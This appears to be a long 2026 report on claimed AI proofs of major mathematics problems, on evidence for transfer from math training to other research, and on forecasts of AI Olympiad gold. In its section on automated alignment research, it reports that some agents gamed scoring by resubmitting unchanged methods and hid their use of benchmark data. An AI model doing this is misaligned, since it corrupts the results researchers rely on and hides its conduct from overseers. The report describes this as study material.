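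The public evidence doesn't settle whether the drafts helped. But even a rumour that someone had solved a particular kind of problem was useful to OpenAI, because it suggested where a large effort might succeed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the wider issue is whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set off a massive AI effort (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

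On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the paper do not contain the same proof. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code correctly solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean code supports the claim that a blowup exists but does not verify the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to read.

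### The 372 results of 6 October

A month later, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day. It had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so it reported results on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI therefore claimed full solutions for just under 6% of the problems posed. The model was newer than Astra and did not have to write its proofs in Lean, so this low rate makes it less likely that Lean alone explains Astra's low Erdős score. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ.

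The average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each reported result cost about eleven times that, or up to $11,000. The upper figure is close to the roughly $10,000 per solution in the Erdős benchmark.

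One of the most important papers did not come from this standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says it is always 1/2. The paper proves that it always lies in the range from 1/8 to 7/8. As a result, the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10⁸. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this a very strong result that nobody had expected to see without a proof of the full hypothesis. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, so it may be less original than it is important.

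Other papers are less certain. One claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. They count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, but nobody had yet checked that the Lean statements matched the original questions. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so it is unclear how much humans contributed to the rest.

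### The claims of 26 October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released them in different ways.

The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves spread. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture grew out of the question of how little space a needle needs to turn around, and mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI released the written proof immediately for others to study and explain.

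The second result contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists use to argue that certain problems have no fast algorithm. A typical problem is to set n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods reduce the base, for example from 2 to 1.3, but under the hypothesis it can't come arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's algorithm supposedly beats this limit. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to lead an independent review. OpenAI published a Lean proof, but warned that practical algorithms will need much more research.

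The third result caused the most argument. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists trust it because its predictions are extremely accurate. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave a 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who kept it private while they checked it.

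On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They released the remaining material, with more explanation, on 25 November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that Lean could not have revealed. The submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, and the Lean theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

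Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". It builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses a proof of that is far off.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, denies that OpenAI solved even half of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the theory. A proof of weak existence shows that some sequence of approximations has a limit, but may establish little about the limit. Woit thinks this is all OpenAI has. After the full release, he repeated his objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* and called the company's description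 of a related result fraudulent, because the theory lacked essential parts of the Standard Model of particle physics.

Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description of the Millennium problem with Witten, is one of the five physicists who accepted the proof. Their judgement and their stronger tests carry weight. But they certified less than a solution to the problem, and Woit's objection is about what the problem requires, which Lean can't check.

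### Where the newest claims stand

More claims followed in November, and checking did not keep up. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He says that Claude then "far outpaced me". Globes reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and at least three others ran the Lean check successfully. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the proof as certified by specialists in computer-checked mathematics. Another Hindustan Times article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), said that nobody outside the team had yet reported comparing the Lean statement with the actual hypothesis. That should be much easier than checking the proof, since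 Lean's library already defines the zeta function.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force. If the claim is correct, it would answer the question that OpenAI's September result left open and disprove version A or B. Their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time of those reports, and nobody outside the team had checked it.

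On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture in computer science that some quantities with simple definitions have no efficient formula-like method of calculation. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but there was no public record of a full review by independent mathematicians. On 24 November OpenAI added nine papers, which included claims about the fastest possible ways to multiply large matrices.

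By late November, several of the biggest claims had strong support from software, but people understood little of the mathematics behind them. Judging from past experience, most of the Lean-verified theorems are probably true, but some will probably turn out to be weaker than announced or more dependent on earlier work.

### Were the gold medals a signal?

People who saw the 2025 medals as a sign that AI would soon do research mathematics were right. OpenAI had credited its medal to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Ten months later it reported that a general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and 14 months later agents running on a newer model solved a Millennium problem. If contest training had only taught models to solve problems that students can finish in an afternoon, progress should have stalled at problems with no known answer.

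But the medals did not guarantee these results. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a new model, thousands of cooperating agents and millions of dollars. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in AutoFyn's test and reached 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, yet solved none of the 68 problems in Bloom's Erdős benchmark. The same model found the Jacobian counterexample, so it could contribute to new mathematics when a mathematician gave it a suitable problem. Contest and benchmark scores seem to show that a model has skills that research needs, but not how often those skills will be enough.

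The order of events also does not prove that one achievement caused the other, since the same improvements in training and computing could have raised both contest scores and research ability. Greg Burnham's criticism of the 2025 exam still holds, because an exam can reveal little about a system's limits even if later systems are very capable.

The sceptics have been more wrong about AI's ability to prove theorems than about its ability to choose what to prove. In March 2026 Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed how AI could help with the many lesser-known problems that few people have time for. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), they noted that frontier research still depended on human judgement, creativity and careful choice of goals. By September, AI was proving theorems well beyond those lesser-known problems, but the questions still came from people like Erdős,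 Riemann and the mathematicians who wrote the Clay problems. Litt has written that in his own work, discovering the right statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. None of the tests described here measures that skill, because each one gives the model a statement to start from.

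## Does mathematical skill carry over to other research?

Training on mathematics often makes a model better at some other tasks, and the models that lead in mathematics are usually strong elsewhere too. Neither fact shows that a model can do research. To show that mathematical training improves other skills, researchers have to change only the training. They can show that models good at mathematics tend to be good at other things by comparing many models' scores. But to show that a model can do research, they have to give it research to do, preferably in a field where a program can't check the result.

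### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on twelve tests. Four of the tests were mathematical, four required reasoning in other subjects, and four covered everyday language skills such as following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Models whose developers had used reinforcement learning did consistently better outside mathematics than models that had learned by imitation, which means learning to reproduce written solutions. (Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.)

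These models also differed in size, design and data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's long worked solutions, after the researchers had removed any with a wrong final answer. Another made its own attempts and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives the percentage scores.

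| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Timing of everyday events | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
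| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, while imitation made the model worse at programming, medicine and all four language tasks. The models' wording suggests a reason. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning departed from the original model's preferred wording at only 14 tokens. The imitation copy did so at 158, many of them words that suit a long calculation but not an email, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

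The amount of transfer is easy to overstate, though, because Huan and colleagues measure it with an index based on relative gains. They divide the gain on each test by the original score, average the results within a group of tests, and divide that average by the one for mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the relative gains on the four language tasks were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, for an average of 51.6%. The average in mathematics was 175.9%, so the index is 51.6/175.9, or 29.3%. Most of that comes from the 182% gain on questions about a conversation, where the original model scored only 10%.

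Planning similarly accounts for two-thirds of the points gained on the other reasoning tests, and imitation raised the planning score more than reinforcement learning did. A very low starting score may mean that the model rarely gave its answer in the expected form before training. If so, part of the apparent transfer is the model learning to use that form. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the other three reasoning tests by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

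### Replications and contrary results

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports the same pattern in two smaller Qwen models trained on identical data by both methods. Other studies found less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models with extra training in mathematics, programming or both improved by 11.1% on mathematics and 5.8% on programming, but got 0.3% worse on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages other skills less than imitation does, but describes the gains outside mathematics as limited.

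Studies also disagree about which subjects help which. According to *When Domains Interact* (2026), training in any of four fields improved a small Qwen model's mathematics. Science improved somewhat with training in other fields, while logic and puzzles hardly improved without practice on logic and puzzles. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Training on mathematics helped in every other field, by up to 25.9 points, while training in other fields had mostly neutral or negative effects outside the field trained. The second paper's figures are statistical bounds on accuracy rather than ordinary test scores, so the comparison is less direct.

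The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. Huan and colleagues' encouraging result therefore depended at least partly on their use of Qwen.

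Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics changes which strategies a model prefers, and that this helps or harms another task depending on what the task needs. Suppose a model solves problems either by deriving a formula or by searching through cases, and uses each half the time. Training raises its use of formulas on mathematics problems to 90% and cuts searching to 10%. In a simplified version of their theory with one training problem, the effect on a different task is:

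new share ∝ old share × (share in mathematics after training / share before)ᶜ

Here c measures how similar the two tasks are in the model's internal representation. If c is 0.5 and the model had also used each strategy half the time on the other task, the new weights are 0.5 × √1.8 = 0.67 for formulas and 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22 for searching. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 75% and 25%. If only searching works on the other task, the model now tries the right strategy half as often as before.

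The theory leaves out a lot, but some evidence supports it. Across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before the training and 2.66 after. The shift can also be useful. On BoxNet, a task outside mathematics, the training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

The contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation has also weakened. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that Huan and colleagues' training was relatively short. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical comparison is uneven, because reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at each problem and imitation only one correct solution. When imitation was given as many attempts to learn from, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it transferred about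 as well as reinforcement learning. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its solutions came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model. The variety of solutions may therefore matter more than the reward. But developers may still need reinforcement learning, because it trained the model that produced most of the best data.

Hou and colleagues' scores also support the suspicion about answer formats. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. On one of them, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the score rose from 9.2%, about what guessing would give, to 45.7%. Several imitation-trained versions scored around 1%, far worse than guessing, which is hard to explain unless the marking program couldn't find their answers. On two of the other tests,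 the gains were only 3.5 and 0.1 points.

Mathematical training seems to improve some other kinds of reasoning, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the test. The experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and all of the tests had known answers. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the leading models. Developers also train those models on programming, science and much else, so the models' skill in other fields may not depend on transfer from mathematics at all.

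### One index for many skills

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, so performance on hard benchmarks is stronger evidence of a model's capability.

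A common formula for scales of this kind, borrowed from educational testing, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with D = 150 and s = 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 50%, a model at 160 about 88%, and a model at 170 about 98%. A ten-point gain in capability can therefore raise the score a lot on one benchmark while barely changing it on another.

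Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for mathematics and for software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155. The model does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Epoch AI adjusts the specialised scales to match the general one, so they can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software.

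In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the mathematics index with 170 but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The three-point gap is small on a scale where 20 points separate GPT-5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it shows that the best model for mathematics need not be the best for programming. It also fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software, and that earlier ones scored below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

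A single index is useful only because models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others. If all we know about a new model is that it did very well on FrontierMath, we can reasonably guess that it is also good at programming and science questions. That guess is less safe for a model built specially for mathematics, such as AlphaProof, which had no use outside formal proofs.

The correlation is weak evidence that mathematical skill caused the other skills. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power for each new model and also trains it separately in mathematics, programming and medicine. All three scores will rise together, even if removing the mathematics training would leave the medicine score unchanged. Leading companies tend to have more computing power, data and staff than others, and they use these in many fields at once. The correlation could also weaken if one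 of them changed its priorities. Because every benchmark needs a way to mark answers, a model could do well on the whole index without being good at work that is hard to mark.

### AI research with a score to improve

AI research is a natural place to look for wider ability because agents can run many of the experiments themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three researchers worked with Anthropic. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and giving in to requests for harmful material.

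For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. They proposed methods, used each one to train a small model for about half an hour, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

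A model that went from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would score 20/40, or 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 0.9 on one benchmark and 0 on another would get √(0.9 × 0) = 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving results on only one. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

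For all ten behaviours, the best method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and for all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they didn't need help choosing a method. However, people had chosen the behaviours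 to study and the benchmarks that defined success.

Even with these precautions, the researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had used benchmark data.

### AI research without one

The same model did far worse on questions that had no built-in score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, and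 web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then marked the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also close to those of the human authors.

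The two agents mainly went wrong in interpreting their results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped each one when it failed, and then presented the failures as a finding. Viet Nguyen, who marked that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

Small tests can miss a real improvement. Suppose a new method raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. A test with 20 cases for each method has only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. For an 80% chance, it needs about 390 cases for each. An agent that stops after 20 will usually discard a good idea and may report that it doesn't work. Mathematics rarely has this problem, because a failed attempt at a proof leaves the question open, and nobody can publish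 it as evidence that the theorem is false.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But the reviewers listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents usually added caveats when they needed to redesign the study. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could in principle supply a reward for training, as a proof grader does in mathematics. They couldn't tell whether their reviewers were reliable, because the reviewers were given no good papers and might have rejected those too.

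Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and co-authored the study. But the low marks seem to reflect real faults, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted either paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with different software, had similar problems on one of the questions. Neither test covers GPT-6 Astra or the other models released since.

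The comparison with Chen and colleagues' experiment is informative because both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, although the scaffolds and questions differed. The results are what we would expect if the narrow-domain argument were right. The model could find and improve methods when it had a program to measure how well they worked, but it did badly when it had to judge for itself whether it had answered the question.

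### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers much more real work. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Half of its researchers each used more than $600 of model time a day.

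These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents discover. An agent can spend a day on work that is useless or that a person would have finished in an hour. The success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July. However, in the last six months of OpenAI's data, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Agents are probably hardest to judge on research with no clear outcome, so the rates may overstate how well they do at research in general.

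OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That alone doesn't prove agents plan badly, since a good decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

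All of this evidence comes from the company that makes the agents, and outsiders can't examine the tasks. It is good evidence that AI now does a lot of the work in AI research, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the steps that agents can't do may delay everything else.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology depends more on physical experiments than mathematics does, and its best-known AI claim of 2026 is in dispute. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude agents in its new biology laboratory had discovered an unusual enzyme system in the genes of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. For 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge database of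 DNA sequences. They picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't know what the system does. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, as saying that the results were very interesting but preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. Another biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Working that out takes laboratory work, which human scientists do at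 Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They used Claude for much of that time and shared key findings with it. Rodríguez Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on any user conversations and says that its biologists had no access to them.

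If Anthropic is right, Mestre's claim makes the agents look better in one respect. With little guidance, they picked out from billions of sequences something that specialists had already thought worth years of study. Choosing what is interesting in messy data is a research skill that no mathematics benchmark tests. If Claude had somehow learned of the pattern from Mestre's work, the search would show very little. Anthropic hasn't published the exact prompts, which would help show how much its scientists contributed. Nobody can yet judge how important the choice was, because that depends on what the enzyme system does.

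### Learning from experience and noticing mistakes

Researchers also have to get better at their own problem as they work on it, sometimes for years. A mathematics benchmark gives a model each problem separately, so the model can score well without remembering anything from one problem to the next. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game to test whether models improve at a difficult task by attempting it. The first results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. But a game is much simpler than a research project, because it has fixed rules and a clear result.

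Many fields also lack a good way to catch mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes vague tasks that are hard for people to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Even if the agents are honest and trying to help, as the paper assumes, their work could look convincing and lead people to trust an unsafe system. In mathematics, Lean or a patient referee can find a false step in a proof. Without a comparable check, a measurement that relies on the same people and agents to judge success would count the mistaken research as a success.

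## Why do the same results support both short and long timelines?

People draw opposite conclusions from the mathematics results because they disagree about how likely those results would be if AI were still far from general research ability. Someone who thinks AI can master mathematics decades before other research will barely change their forecast when it does, while someone who thinks the two abilities develop together will expect the rest to follow soon. Many people published forecasts of Olympiad gold before July 2025, and a few said in advance how a gold medal would change their views, so readers can compare what they expected with what they concluded.

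### The bet on Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Olympiad contestant, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at least once from 2022 to 2025, within the students' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

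Christiano confirmed after the 2025 results that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but none did. He defined the hardest problem as Problem 6, or as Problem 3 if that was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. The exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution of Problem 6 that year would not have counted even if it had been fast enough. In 2025 the hardest problem under his definition was Problem 6, which neither gold-level system solved.

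Yudkowsky and Christiano had both considered gold unlikely, giving it probabilities of 16% and 8%. Christiano valued Yudkowsky's win at one "bit" of credit because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his own. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was just 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. He first suggested that an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, but then withdrew this as a recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

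In a comment on Manifold's play-money betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he was mainly worried about a traditional automated theorem prover. He thought such a system might solve Problems 1 and 4 and certain types of geometry, inequality and equation problems that suit machines. He expected this to be enough for gold in 10–20% of years, probably when the cutoff was 28 points or lower. He considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

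Two language models won gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35. Christiano was wrong about how AI would reach gold, but his doubts about hard combinatorics held up, at least that year. Before the contest, he had written that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

His scoring rules also affect how much the result proved. He accepted a company's own grading if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's self-graded score qualified. He allowed a system to write many proofs and pick one automatically, but not a company to run a hundred full attempts and report the best. OpenAI and DeepMind never published how many attempts they made, so outsiders can't fully check whether they met this condition.

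### What other forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%.

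Superforecasters and experts underestimated AI on other tests too. Across four AI questions, including the Olympiad and a set of competition problems called MATH, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But neither group was generally more accurate over the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so a general reluctance to expect change doesn't explain their mistakes about AI.

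Expectations had risen a lot by summer 2025, though not steadily. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest and allowed either Lean or ordinary proofs. Its probability was 77% with 52 traders, 52% with 216, and 43% with 329. One commenter noted that leading language models had scored under 5% on that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Another thought systems like AlphaProof were better than language models at proofs.

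Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, answered narrower questions. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had only 15 forecasters in March 2025. Their median date was November 2025, with the middle half of the probability between June 2025 and August 2026. The experimental models of July 2025 could not settle this question because the public had no access to them. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required an open-source system. Its median was July 2026 in October 2024, with 281 forecasts, and still fell in the summer of 2026 with 296. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) lists the medians for both questions just before the 2025 contest.

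| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Feb 2022 | Gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 | 8% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | Feb 2022 | Same | At least 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Christiano | Feb 2022 | Hardest problem solved in any of those years | 4% | No |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes |
| Domain experts | 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes |
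| Manifold traders | July 2025 | Yudkowsky wins the bet | 45% | Yes |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Gold by a publicly available language model | Median of 10 Jan 2026 | DeepSeekMath-V2 reported a gold-level score in late 2025 |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Gold by an open-source AI | Median of 21 June 2026 | NVIDIA's entry reached gold in July 2026 |

The last two outcomes are only approximate matches, because DeepSeek's result came after the contest and either system might not qualify under a detailed rule. Even so, the Metaculus dates look far more accurate than the 2022 probabilities. The Metaculus forecasters had the advantage of seeing AlphaProof's silver medal and the first reasoning models.

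The medal should therefore have surprised people by different amounts depending on when they last made a forecast, even if they agreed about everything else. Christiano measured surprise in bits, the number of times an event's probability had to double to reach 100%. Starting from 8%, that takes about 3.6 doublings. Someone who started at 8% in 2022 and had moved to the market's 45% by July 2025 had already made about 2.5 of those doublings, so the announcements added only the remaining 1.1 or so.

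"Gold" also covered two different events, a medal for a specialised prover and a medal for a general-purpose model. In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, TheBayesian (2025) was not surprised that DeepMind reached gold, since the problems were unusually easy and the previous year's formal system might have managed it, but was quite surprised that OpenAI did it with an ordinary reasoning model. DeepMind had in fact used a language model too. A gold medal for a specialised prover would have revealed little about ability in other kinds of work. Most of the forecasts in the table accepted either kind of system, so they don't show what people expected of general-purpose models.

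### From a medal to a timeline

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change a timeline. Suppose someone thinks short and long timelines are equally likely. They also think gold had an 80% chance if timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long. After the medal, the probability of short timelines is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

A second person agrees with the first about everything except the chance of gold if timelines are long, which they put at 70%. Their probability of short timelines after seeing the result is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.35), or 53%. The same result raised the first person's probability by 17 percentage points and the second person's by three.

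If no AI had won gold, the first person should have dropped to 25% and the second to 40%. Anyone who considers the medal strong evidence for short timelines should have been prepared to lengthen their timelines a lot if the systems had failed.

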